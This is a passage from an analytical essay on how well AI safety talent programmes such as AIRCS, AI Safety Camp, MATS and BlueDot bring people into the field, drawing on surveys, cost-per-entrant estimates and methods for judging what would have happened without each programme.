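| December 2019 | Participants who had taken jobs or internships in technical AI safety | 12 |
| December 2019 | Participants whom MIRI had hired | 6 |

The first two figures are from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the third is from CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019), and the last two are from CFAR's progress report from the end of that year. Participants who did not join MIRI went to employers including the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using machine learning to help people reason.

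The size of the workshops gives a rough estimate of the share of participants who found safety positions. MIRI counted eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. The staff put recent attendance at about 15, and the French applicant thought about 20 people attended his. That makes 240 to 320 places by the end of 2019, and the 12 people who found safety positions would be 4% to 5% of that number. But some people came more than once. If a quarter of the places went to returning participants, there were 180 to 240 participants, and 5% to 7% of them had found safety positions. One more workshop in early 2020 brings the total to between 255 and 340 places.

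This rate could be too low or too high. CFAR expected more participants to move into alignment research later, because earlier programmes had taken a couple of years to show their full effects. At the time of the count, the first AIRCS participants had attended less than two years earlier, and the latest only weeks earlier. The count also leaves out policy work. The rate could be too high because some of the 12 may have been heading for the field before they came, like the participant doing a related PhD. Three of the 12 had also left their positions by December 2019 and were not working as alignment researchers, although two of those positions were internships and would have ended anyway.

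CFAR believed that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in 9 of the 12 cases. In August, only about half of the eight people with full-time jobs had said that the workshops played a substantial part. Both can be true, because a conversation that makes someone slightly more confident about a decision could be non-trivial without being substantial. Neither shows how many people entered the field who otherwise wouldn't have. Respondents to a 2020 survey of people in the field also gave AIRCS some credit. CFAR admitted that neither its staff nor the participants were very good at predicting what would have happened without the workshops. In the same year, 80,000 Hours found that such claims can become much smaller after follow-up questions.

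The effect on MIRI is clearer. It added three researchers in 2018 and, according to MIRI's *December 2019 newsletter* (2019), five more in 2019, with another due to start in February 2020. If all six workshop participants it hired were researchers, AIRCS supplied most of this growth. One of the six was Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer who had worked on self-driving cars. MIRI still missed its target of ten. In May 2019 it thought about ten of the 2018 participants had good prospects of joining within a year, but by December it had hired only six people from all the workshops combined.

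CFAR also listed 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and found that 38 had attended a workshop of some sort. It thought workshops had played a non-trivial part in at least 15 of their careers. The figures include workshops other than AIRCS, and attendance is weak evidence of how someone entered the field. In December 2018, for example, CFAR ran a workshop for most of the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the five organisations, so some of the 38 probably attended their first workshop after they were hired.

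### Whether CFAR worked for MIRI

AIRCS took up about a third of CFAR's staff time in 2018 and 2019. Including the summer programme, about half of CFAR's workshops in those years were for recruiting and training technical safety researchers. CFAR still presented itself as an organisation that taught people to reason better, which some people thought concealed its real purpose.

In October 2021, in an online discussion of people's experiences at CFAR and MIRI, one person suggested that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. A senior CFAR staff member replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Someone else found the reply misleading, though probably not intentionally, because outsiders cared about whether the criticism had been right. CFAR had done very little public work since the pandemic began.

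A former colleague said that most of CFAR's programmes between 2015 and 2018 were not meant to supply MIRI with people, although its staff looked for promising candidates and ran a few events for that purpose. By the same account, AIRCS began as a fairly independent project with help from CFAR and gradually became one of the most important things CFAR did.

The 60% figure is a little high if it refers to workshops, and some participants who found safety work went to other employers. But CFAR had made much the same admission in 2019, when it wrote that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI and that donors who thought little of MIRI's research should value CFAR less as a result. This matters for AIRCS too, because half of its known successes depended on one employer with one main project.

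### Why the workshops ended

MIRI planned to run ten workshops in 2020, but only one had taken place when the pandemic reached California. In early March, CFAR cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, according to its *December newsletter*.

By the end of 2020, MIRI had also lost its main reason for holding the workshops. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had gone about it badly. Part of the trouble was that the researchers were making slow progress and thought advanced AI might arrive before they finished.

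MIRI therefore no longer needed to hire engineers for the project or pay for workshops to find them. In 2021, the senior member of CFAR's staff gave this as the main reason AIRCS had not resumed once vaccines were available. Some people at CFAR wanted to run something similar if another organisation would cover the costs or lend researchers. MIRI still had no workshops planned in 2023, which left programmers outside EA with one fewer way into the field. CFAR has since returned to general workshops on reasoning, which participants pay to attend.

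The change of direction also affected people MIRI had already hired. Some of the people on the failed project left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different research. MIRI said some were leaving because it was giving up the kind of work that suited them best. Their next jobs may not have been in AI safety. Most other employers in the field worked with machine learning, where Haskell experience was less useful, though a good programmer could retrain.

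MIRI did not name the people who left and had published little of their work, so outsiders cannot follow the careers of the six participants it hired as they can those of the Open Phil fellows. AIRCS quite possibly brought several people into AI safety who had left the field by the end of 2021.

Some of MIRI's other recruits did not depend on the project. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, studied how to align machine learning systems and published his work throughout 2020. That year he also began mentoring Adam Shimi, one of the AISC participants.

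## Asking people already in the field what brought them there

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 242 people what had helped them get where they were. It picked people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it thought valuable, rather than following a programme's participants over time. Respondents gave 80,000 Hours a great deal of credit and CFAR somewhat less, and some of CFAR's credit was for AIRCS.

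Asking people in the field what brought them there avoids some of the double counting that comes from adding up each programme's successes, since each person counts only once. It can also pick up influences that have no list of participants, such as a friend or a book.

Surveying people already in the field cannot give a programme's success rate. Suppose 40 people in a field credit a website and 10 credit a workshop. If 50,000 people read the website and 50 attended the workshop, then one in five attendees credits the workshop, while one in 1,250 readers credits the website. An evaluator would also need to know how many similar people read the same website or attended the same workshop but did not enter the field. Open Philanthropy's survey had no such comparison group.

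### Who took part

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in several fields, including technical AI safety and biosecurity, to recommend people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. It wanted people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-term future. As a rough standard, the recommender should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field.

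Between September and November 2020, 217 of the 242 completed the survey. This 90% response rate is remarkable because the survey probably took most people about three hours, although they received $200, which they could donate. Response bias is therefore a much smaller problem than in Arb's survey of AISC participants, to which about 10% replied. However, the sample was already biased by the advisers' choice of whom to recommend.

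Many respondents worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the EA movement. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do next. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) has separate groups for technical AI work and AI policy, but about 15% of respondents had a clear interest in two or more areas, and many were young enough that their plans were uncertain. The scores for each influence combine all these people, so a high score does not show that an influence brought people into AI safety in particular.

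The respondents had unusually strong academic backgrounds. About 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

### Four measures of influence

The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had led them to do more good than they would expect of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then picked the four most important. They saw a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with EA only after answering these questions. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them and named the three that had helped most.

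Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Based on the list of 34? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Up to four most important influences of any kind | No |
| Mentions | Whether a respondent brought up an influence anywhere in the open questions | No |
| Impact points | How much each influence helped or hindered | Yes |
| Top influences | Up to three most helpful influences | Yes |

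A rating of "slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent ratings for hindering were worth −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. They could also tick more than one rating for the same influence, and Open Philanthropy then took the average.

Suppose three people rate a workshop and a podcast. The workshop helped the first person a lot (10 points) and helped the second (3 points). The third ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped", which average 1 point, so the workshop's total is 14. All three say the podcast helped, so its total is 9.

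Open Philanthropy also weighted each measure by its advisers' best guess at how much good each respondent's career would do. If the first two people in the example have a weight of 20 and the third 200, the workshop scores 10 × 20 + 3 × 20 + 1 × 200 = 460 points and the podcast scores 3 × 20 + 3 × 20 + 3 × 200 = 720. The podcast is now ahead because it did more for the person whose career the advisers valued most.

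One adviser set a weight for each of the 217 respondents, including many the adviser did not know, and other advisers changed the weights they disagreed with. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. People who had been in the field longer tended to have higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. When Open Philanthropy left out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, its main results hardly changed. That is reassuring about the people its advisers knew least, but the calculation still included the few respondents with very large weights.

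OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The survey took place just before a group of them left to start Anthropic.

### What respondents credited

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose places 80,000 Hours in the top group. The others in that group were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. CFAR was in a second group with OpenAI and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. These three matched or beat the top group on some measures but did worse on others.

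CFAR owed its position to its general workshops, AIRCS and a summer programme it ran with MIRI. When a respondent listed AIRCS as a top factor or top influence, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon had recommended. AIRCS therefore has no published score of its own. It mattered more than CFAR's score suggests if most of CFAR's credit came from AIRCS, because MIRI received an equal amount, but it mattered less if respondents were mainly thinking of CFAR's general workshops.

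The score for 80,000 Hours has a similar problem because it combines the website, the podcast and individual advice, and only the advice is comparable to the other three programmes. When people named the advice, Open Philanthropy usually gave half the credit to the adviser personally.

AISC is in neither group, but this is weak evidence against it. Only about 100 people had taken part in the first four camps, and Open Philanthropy published just the ten highest scores on each measure, so AISC could have ranked eleventh or scored close to zero. Open Philanthropy withheld the other scores because it thought readers would judge low-scoring organisations more harshly than the evidence justified. The Open Phil AI Fellowship is also in neither group, but anyone it helped may have credited Open Philanthropy instead.

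The rankings are based on small numbers of people. CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute had the third to fifth highest unweighted scores for top factors, but fewer than 16 people named each of them. Inviting a few different people could have changed the order.

Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writing 20–30%, and groups, forums and other meeting places 10–20%. In the open questions, respondents could also name people they had talked to. On the top-factors measure, organisations received about 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writing 15% and meeting places 10%.

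Even the 40% figure overstates the importance of organisations, because it leaves out most of what respondents wrote. About 62% of the 867 top factors they listed were not an organisation, a piece of writing, a meeting place or a specific person. Some of these related to EA generally, such as "conversations with EAs", and others were a supportive family or an open-minded temperament. Organisations therefore made up only about 15% of all top factors.

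Personal contacts also helped introduce people to EA or related ideas. Open Philanthropy found that another person had been involved in 36% of cases, but respondents named no individual more than twice, so a funder could not have produced the same result by supporting a few unusually persuasive people.

The highest-scoring influences in the survey received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and none received over 10% of the total. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the others. 80,000 Hours did very well, but for most people it was probably one of several things that helped.

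### How far to trust the answers

Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. This favours 80,000 Hours, which was active throughout those years, over AIRCS and AISC, which only began in 2018. Half of the respondents had come across EA or related ideas by 2015, and people usually took two to four years to impress the advisers enough to be recommended. A programmer who first took AI risk seriously at an AIRCS workshop in 2019 would generally have been too new to be invited.

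Some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. They probably knew more people whom those organisations had helped and so were more likely to recommend them. The survey also missed almost everyone who had started towards this kind of work and then given up. If a workshop persuaded one person to enter AI safety and discouraged another from doing so, only the first would have been likely to take part in the survey.

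This makes it hard to learn much about harm. For nearly every influence, less than 10% of the impact points were negative. Respondents reacted badly more often to organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community, which includes CFAR and whose members try to improve how they reason. Some of these influences still scored highly overall.

Open Philanthropy could also see who had written each answer. Respondents knew it might fund them or their employer in future, which may have made some reluctant to criticise organisations it supported. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the two measures based on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents named influences unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, partly because respondents may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations on the list.

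Prompting changed the results for other influences too. Local and student EA groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the weighted measures based on open questions, but fourth or seventh on those based on the list. Rose examined 50 responses and found that about 20% were inconsistent. These respondents had first named an organisation, a piece of writing or a meeting place as one of their most important influences of any kind, but then preferred one from the list that they hadn't mentioned.

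Rose suspected that some people who saw an organisation's name on the list were answering whether they liked it. But the list may also have reminded them of help they had forgotten. Since it was unclear which measures were more accurate, Rose recommended giving all four about equal weight. The high position of 80,000 Hours is less doubtful than CFAR's, because 80,000 Hours did well with or without the list.

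### Anyone in EA

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, from the same year, had no invitation list and about ten times as many respondents. It asked them to choose up to three factors that had most increased their ability to have a positive impact.

| Factor | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Personal contacts in EA | 38.7% |
| Website of 80,000 Hours | 37.1% |
| GiveWell | 32.1% |
| Groups of EA members | 25.6% |
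| Books about EA | 21.5% |
| Podcast of 80,000 Hours | 20.6% |

80,000 Hours and personal contacts therefore rank highly even when a funder hasn't chosen the respondents. But this is weaker evidence about AI safety than Open Philanthropy's survey, because many people in EA do good mainly by giving money away. That is why GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, came third. Someone could also choose the 80,000 Hours website because it had helped them find a well-paid job and donate more.

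The 37.1% also refers to the website, which hundreds of thousands of people visited each year. Individual advice was a separate option, and people who were highly involved in EA chose it more often than others did. This difference does not show that advice made anyone more involved, because highly involved people had more opportunities to use it and 80,000 Hours preferred to advise people like them.

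Rethink Priorities also asked what had harmed people's involvement in EA. Respondents again chose personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%) most often, probably because so many had come across them. More than half (57.5%) chose none of the options.

The survey also asked what had helped or hindered respondents in staying involved in EA over the previous year. Personal contacts were the only factor that had affected most respondents either way. People who had already left EA were unlikely to take the survey, so it may underestimate how often something drove people away. The result is still weak evidence that friends and colleagues kept people in the movement more than articles or podcasts did, at least during the first year of the pandemic.

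### The survey again in 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 60% of them named at least one programme or organisation funded by Bergal's team among the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents most often named university groups (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). The question was open-ended, but respondents knew who was asking, and Open Philanthropy had found some of them through organisations that recruit and train newcomers.

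The later survey shows the effect of prompting more clearly, because there are figures for the same influences with and without a list. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, published the figures for the question with a list in its appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Open Philanthropy had supplied them, rounded to the nearest five.

| Influence | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
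|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| EA conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong | 12 | 40 |

Both columns count people who placed an influence among their top four. The numbers should be higher with a list, since parents and childhood interests no longer take up places. That alone would have raised everything on the list by a similar proportion, but university groups gained about 10%, 80,000 Hours nearly doubled and Open Philanthropy more than quadrupled. 80,000 Hours was well behind university groups when Open Philanthropy asked without a list, and well ahead of them when it provided one.

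The choice of respondents can matter just as much. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, it asked which EA organisation or other EA resource had influenced their careers most. About 61% chose 80,000 Hours, and 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Neither CFAR nor AISC is in Bergal's table of common answers to the open question, even though the table includes influences that only five people named. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. CFAR's absence is easy to explain, because AIRCS had stopped by then and CFAR was doing little else in public. AISC ran three camps in those years, with about 90 participants in total. If it had been decisive for many people whom Open Philanthropy considered promising, at least a few should have named it. But Arb's estimate would produce only four to nine such people from those camps, and some of them may not have received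 an invitation to the survey.

### Two careers, seen backwards

Bergal also asked several people now working on AI risk how they got into the field. Their accounts show why it is difficult to divide the credit for a career among different influences. Because she chose people whose work she thought valuable, and her team funds many of the programmes they mention, we can't tell from these accounts how common such influences are.

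Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of AI models. He came across LessWrong and EA at 14 through fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and at 17 or 18 he made friends in the community at a summer programme. At Cambridge he joined the EA group, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser persuaded him that he could try AI safety without being sure he wanted to do it for life, and put him in touch with researchers. Nanda already knew some of them but had never thought to ask for their help.

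He finished his degree in 2020, when the pandemic made a master's course unappealing, and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He took three AI safety internships instead, followed by a job at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours could reasonably count this as a career change, though he might not have booked the call without the Cambridge group, or taken the internships in a normal year. If he had listed the fan fiction, the summer programme, the group and the call as his four top factors, the call would have received a quarter of the credit. Open Philanthropy would normally have split that quarter between 80,000 Hours and the adviser, giving each an eighth.

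AISC's organisers count Marius Hobbhahn among their alumni at Apollo Research. Someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He told Bergal that grants from the LTFF had removed his worries about money, and that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research plans and met some of its first staff. He also credited people he admired who were already considering AI safety and steered him towards it, and others who encouraged him to start Apollo. His published account does not mention AISC. He might have said more if Bergal had asked about the camp by name, but his account offers little evidence that Apollo exists because of AISC.

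Bergal believes that before 2023 many more of the people now doing valuable work on AI safety arrived through EA, whereas newcomers today often encounter AI safety directly. If so, surveying recent entrants would be a poor way to learn what worked between 2016 and 2021, and the 2020 survey is a poor guide to what works now.

### Later surveys of researchers

Most other research on people in the field does not focus on how they entered it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, mainly about their personalities and opinions. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* is more relevant because it describes the paths that individual researchers took. All of them had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics at university. Nonlinear warned that its interviewees were not a random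 sample and included only people who had succeeded.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI also recommended ways for newcomers to gain the necessary skills. Several named BlueDot's online courses, and others named MATS or AI policy fellowships. AISC was still running but was not among the six programmes or groups of fellowships that came up more than once. Its low cost and openness to beginners may matter more to applicants than to employers.

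## Estimates of who would have entered anyway, and at what cost

Knowing that people in the field credit a programme doesn't tell a donor how much it costs to add one more person. Most attempts to put a price on this come down to the same calculation:

cost per counterfactual entrant = spending ÷ (participants × share who enter × share of entrants due to the programme)

Suppose the workshop in the earlier example cost $80,000. Of its 100 participants, 30 entered the field, and 8 of those 30 (about 27%) would not have entered without it. The cost per additional entrant is therefore $80,000 ÷ 8, or $10,000. An evaluator who assumed that the workshop had caused all 30 to enter would estimate about $2,700. The share of entrants due to a programme is mostly guesswork, and halving it doubles the estimated cost per additional entrant.

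### The price of a researcher from AI Safety Camp

Arb Research used a version of this calculation for AISC, assuming about 100 participants a year. It combined the last two shares into a single estimate that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

| Annual budget | Rate | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
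| $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The range people usually quote, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from the two middle results, which pair the smaller budget with the lower rate and the larger budget with the higher rate. This pairing would make sense if a better-funded camp converted twice as many people, but Arb had no evidence of that. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000. Most of its width comes from the budgets, which differ by a factor of five, while the rates differ by a factor of two.

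The organisers proposed both budgets for later camps. The five camps held from 2018 to 2021 cost only about $76,000 in total for 121 participants. If Arb's rate applied to those camps, they brought in 6 to 12 people for roughly $6,000 to $13,000 each. If they brought in two or three, the cost was $25,000 to $38,000 per person.

None of these figures includes unpaid time. Volunteers organised the early camps, and participants put in about 100 hours each. If 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, that is 1,000 to 2,000 hours of participants' work for each new researcher. Valued at $20 an hour, this work would add $20,000 to $40,000 to the cost per new researcher. The work also produced research, but the unpaid time matters when comparing the camps with programmes that pay participants, such as MATS, which paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023.

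The cost per entrant is even harder to estimate for the other three programmes. The Open Phil AI Fellowship cost about $239,000 per fellow. Even if all seven students on the strict count had entered the field because of it, it would have cost just over $1 million per entrant, though the money also paid for years of research. AIRCS's organisers published neither its total cost nor its attendance, and 80,000 Hours spent its money on several causes.

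### Compared with paying people to train

Arb compared the cost of AISC with what the LTFF paid people to prepare for AI safety research. Grants that mentioned "upskilling" averaged $53,000 for a year's support. Arb assumed, generously to the grants, that each one produced a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded, and AISC's cost was still similar or lower.

The comparison is loose. The $53,000 is an annual rate, so a person who needed only six months of training cost the fund about half as much. The $53,000 also covers living expenses, which AISC participants had to pay themselves. The two kinds of support often go to the same person at different stages. If Vojtěch Kovařík needed both the Madrid camp and his later LTFF grant, the cost of his entry includes both. Arb acknowledged that programmes at different stages complement each other, and that makes it odd to ask which is cheaper.

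### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact published better figures for an online AI alignment course it ran in 2022, just after the low-attention years. It received 450 applications, made 342 offers and spent about £440 per student. It judged from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 (5.3%) were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni and looked them up online, and concluded that 123 (36.0%, though BlueDot gives 37%) were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

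BlueDot credits the course with 20 of the 105 additional people who entered. It had asked applicants about their career plans, and the other 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. The 20 had intended to do something else or had no plans. They made up 5.8% of the students, and the cost works out at about £7,500 for each of them.

Recording people's plans before the course was better than asking them years later what they would have done. But BlueDot wrote that "most of the 20" would not otherwise have been working in AI safety, and then used all 20 in its conclusion. If the true number was 12, the cost was about £12,500 per person. ChatGPT's release between the course and the count could also have drawn some of these people in without the course. However, 20 could also be too low, because some of the 85 had only tentative plans and might never have acted on them.

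The 5.8% is close to the 7.9% that Arb found at AISC, but this is weak evidence for either figure, because both organisations assumed that people who had shown little sign of entering the field beforehand would have stayed out. If that assumption is wrong, both figures are too high.

### Fellowships for people who are nearly there

MATS reports much higher rates of entry than BlueDot. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46% of the alumni), 35 were working or interning in alignment and 21 were doing independent alignment research, a total of 56, or 78%. The rate among all alumni would be 36% if everyone who did not reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed.

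A later survey gives an even higher figure. MATS analysed 106 responses from the third quarter of 2025, and its results table implies that 101 respondents (95%) worked at an AI safety organisation. But its written summary puts the rate at 50–80% or more. The table also implies that 86 respondents worked at a frontier AI company, so at least 81 must be in both categories. Either the categories overlap that much or some responses were miscoded. MATS advises treating the survey results as an upper bound because of response bias.

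For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay (2026) collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, rather than relying on survey replies. About 80% still seemed to be working in AI safety, though Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition. The data include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who had given up on AI safety might well have left it off.

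| Programme | People counted | Working in AI safety | Credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC, camps 4–6 | 101 | No comparable count | 8 (7.9%) |
| BlueDot, 2022 | 342 | 123 (36.0%) | 20 (5.8%) |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 | 56 (78%) | No estimate |
| Nine fellowships | 647 | About 80% | No estimate |

The third column is not a ranking. Suppose a fellowship accepts 100 people who already have research experience and contacts in the field. Without the fellowship, 80 of them would have found safety jobs, and with it, 85 do. An introductory course takes 100 beginners, of whom 5 would have entered the field without it and 13 do with it. The course added eight people and the fellowship five, even though a much larger share of the fellows entered the field.

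MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done in those months instead, allowing more than one answer. About 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose the same with a mentor, and 21% chose a job outside alignment at a technology company. At least about a quarter might therefore have done alignment research that winter anyway, but the answers cover only a few months.

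In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, thought this might be the most important finding in the report. Her *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) argued that people willing to do the work unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without help. The other 70% did not necessarily need MATS, because some of them could have gone straight into a paid job.

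### What the price leaves out

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not try to choose people who would otherwise stay out. The cost per counterfactual entrant does not count the benefit of speeding up people who would have entered anyway. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes someone who would probably have reached AI governance eventually but says that a grant and a fellowship made them useful much sooner.

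Counting years of work instead of people solves part of the problem. If BlueDot's course brought each of the 85 people with existing plans into the field six months early, they added about 42 years of work. The other 20 would have added 200 years if they each stayed for ten. Early years may be worth more than later ones if advanced AI is coming soon, though people who arrive late often bring experience from elsewhere. In MATS's survey, 14% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six, which suggests that the time saved can be modest, at least for research output.

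Programmes look cheaper than they are when several count the same entrant. Of Clay's 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and nine people had gone directly between MATS and AISC. The alumni figures for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people, presumably because some attended two of the nine. Suppose three programmes each spent $100,000 and each counted the same ten entrants. Each would report a cost of $10,000 per entrant, but if the entrants needed all three programmes, the true cost would be $30,000 per entrant.

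A donor who funds the whole pipeline can avoid double counting by dividing total spending by the number of distinct people. Dividing the credit among programmes is harder. One method is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what each programme adds across every order in which the programmes could have arrived. If a person needed both of two programmes, or if either would have been enough, each programme gets half the credit. The shares always add up to one person. But calculating them requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of programmes, which is harder to find out than what would have happened without one of them.

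Headcounts also don't measure how good the new researchers are, and Arb did not try to assess the quality of their work. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, guessed that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, a programme that attracted one outstanding person could be worth more than one that attracted ten average people. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to those it nearly rejected.

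It is hard to predict who will be outstanding. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". This favours programmes that accept many people cheaply, as AISC did in its early years, over those that try to select a few outstanding people.

An entrant may also take a job that someone equally good would have filled. If half of a programme's counterfactual entrants took such jobs, the cost of adding one person to the field would double. This was probably less of a problem in 2018 than now, when there are far more trained applicants. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* makes the related criticism that recent programmes mostly produce researchers, although advocates and people who can run organisations are scarcer.

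New researchers also need funding. Arb calculated from the LTFF's grants that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. A person who costs $30,000 to recruit and then does five years of research at that rate costs $430,000 in total, of which recruitment is 7%. The total would be $406,000 with Arb's lowest recruitment cost, $6,000, and $460,000 with its highest, $60,000. Whether the research is worth $80,000 a year therefore matters much more than the cost of recruitment.

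Arb replied that a company or government may end up paying the researcher, in which case the original donor gets the work without paying for it. If the same donor has to pay, recruiting someone new makes sense only when there is more money than good research to spend it on. Funders said they had such a surplus in the years when AI safety got little attention. In 2026, the shortage is partly one of people to give the money away. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that millions will go unspent for each grantmaker the organization fails to hire.

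An objection to these programs is that some participants end up making AI more powerful. One of MATS's 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, and two more alumni doing such work replied too late to be included. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 (4.6%) worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams. Some of them may have had jobs with little effect on the pace of AI development.

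Defenders of training programmes point out that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this helps only if the ratio matters more than the speed of AI development, and critics usually worry about speed. A better reply is that programmes should be blamed only for harm they caused, just as they should be credited only with people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Noam Brown, for example, was already known for his poker program and would almost certainly have gone on to advance AI without an Open Phil AI Fellowship.

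### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run BlueDot's 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so organisers can "never know" which of the participants' later steps it caused. Thomas-Walters, who quotes this, thinks organisers could learn much more than they do. She checked 17 AI safety training programmes, including AISC, BlueDot and MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or other non-participants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

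AISC was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for it, about what the whole 2021 camp had cost. Kidd suspected that AISC did this because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results.

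Thomas-Walters recommends a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. People who scored 71 are probably much like those who scored 69. If 30% of the applicants just above the line work in AI safety 18 months later, and 20% of those just below it do, the programme is the most likely reason for the difference. A full analysis would estimate how the rate of entry rises with the score on each side of 70 and measure the jump there. The organisers already have the scores and could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn, though they would need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

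The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, so it could miss a large effect on the strongest participants. Rejected applicants may also join another programme, and the comparison then measures how much better the original programme was than the alternatives. That would have been less of a problem in 2018, when there were few alternatives. The method also requires selectors to follow the scores. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied a prestigious fellowship at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and warned that regression discontinuity does not suit many ways of funding science.

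Evaluators have nevertheless used such comparisons for other research training. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships. Winning one led to about one more publication in the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. Like most of the Open Phil fellows, these applicants were already on their way to research careers.

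Medical graduates at an earlier stage seem to have changed course more. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness) followed 3,075 doctors who applied to an NIH training programme between 1965 and 1975. Participants were twice as likely to choose research as similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place. However, the programme also let doctors avoid the Vietnam War draft, so it probably attracted many who had no firm plans to do research. AISC's applicants had usually been thinking about alignment for years, which left less room for the camp to change their minds.

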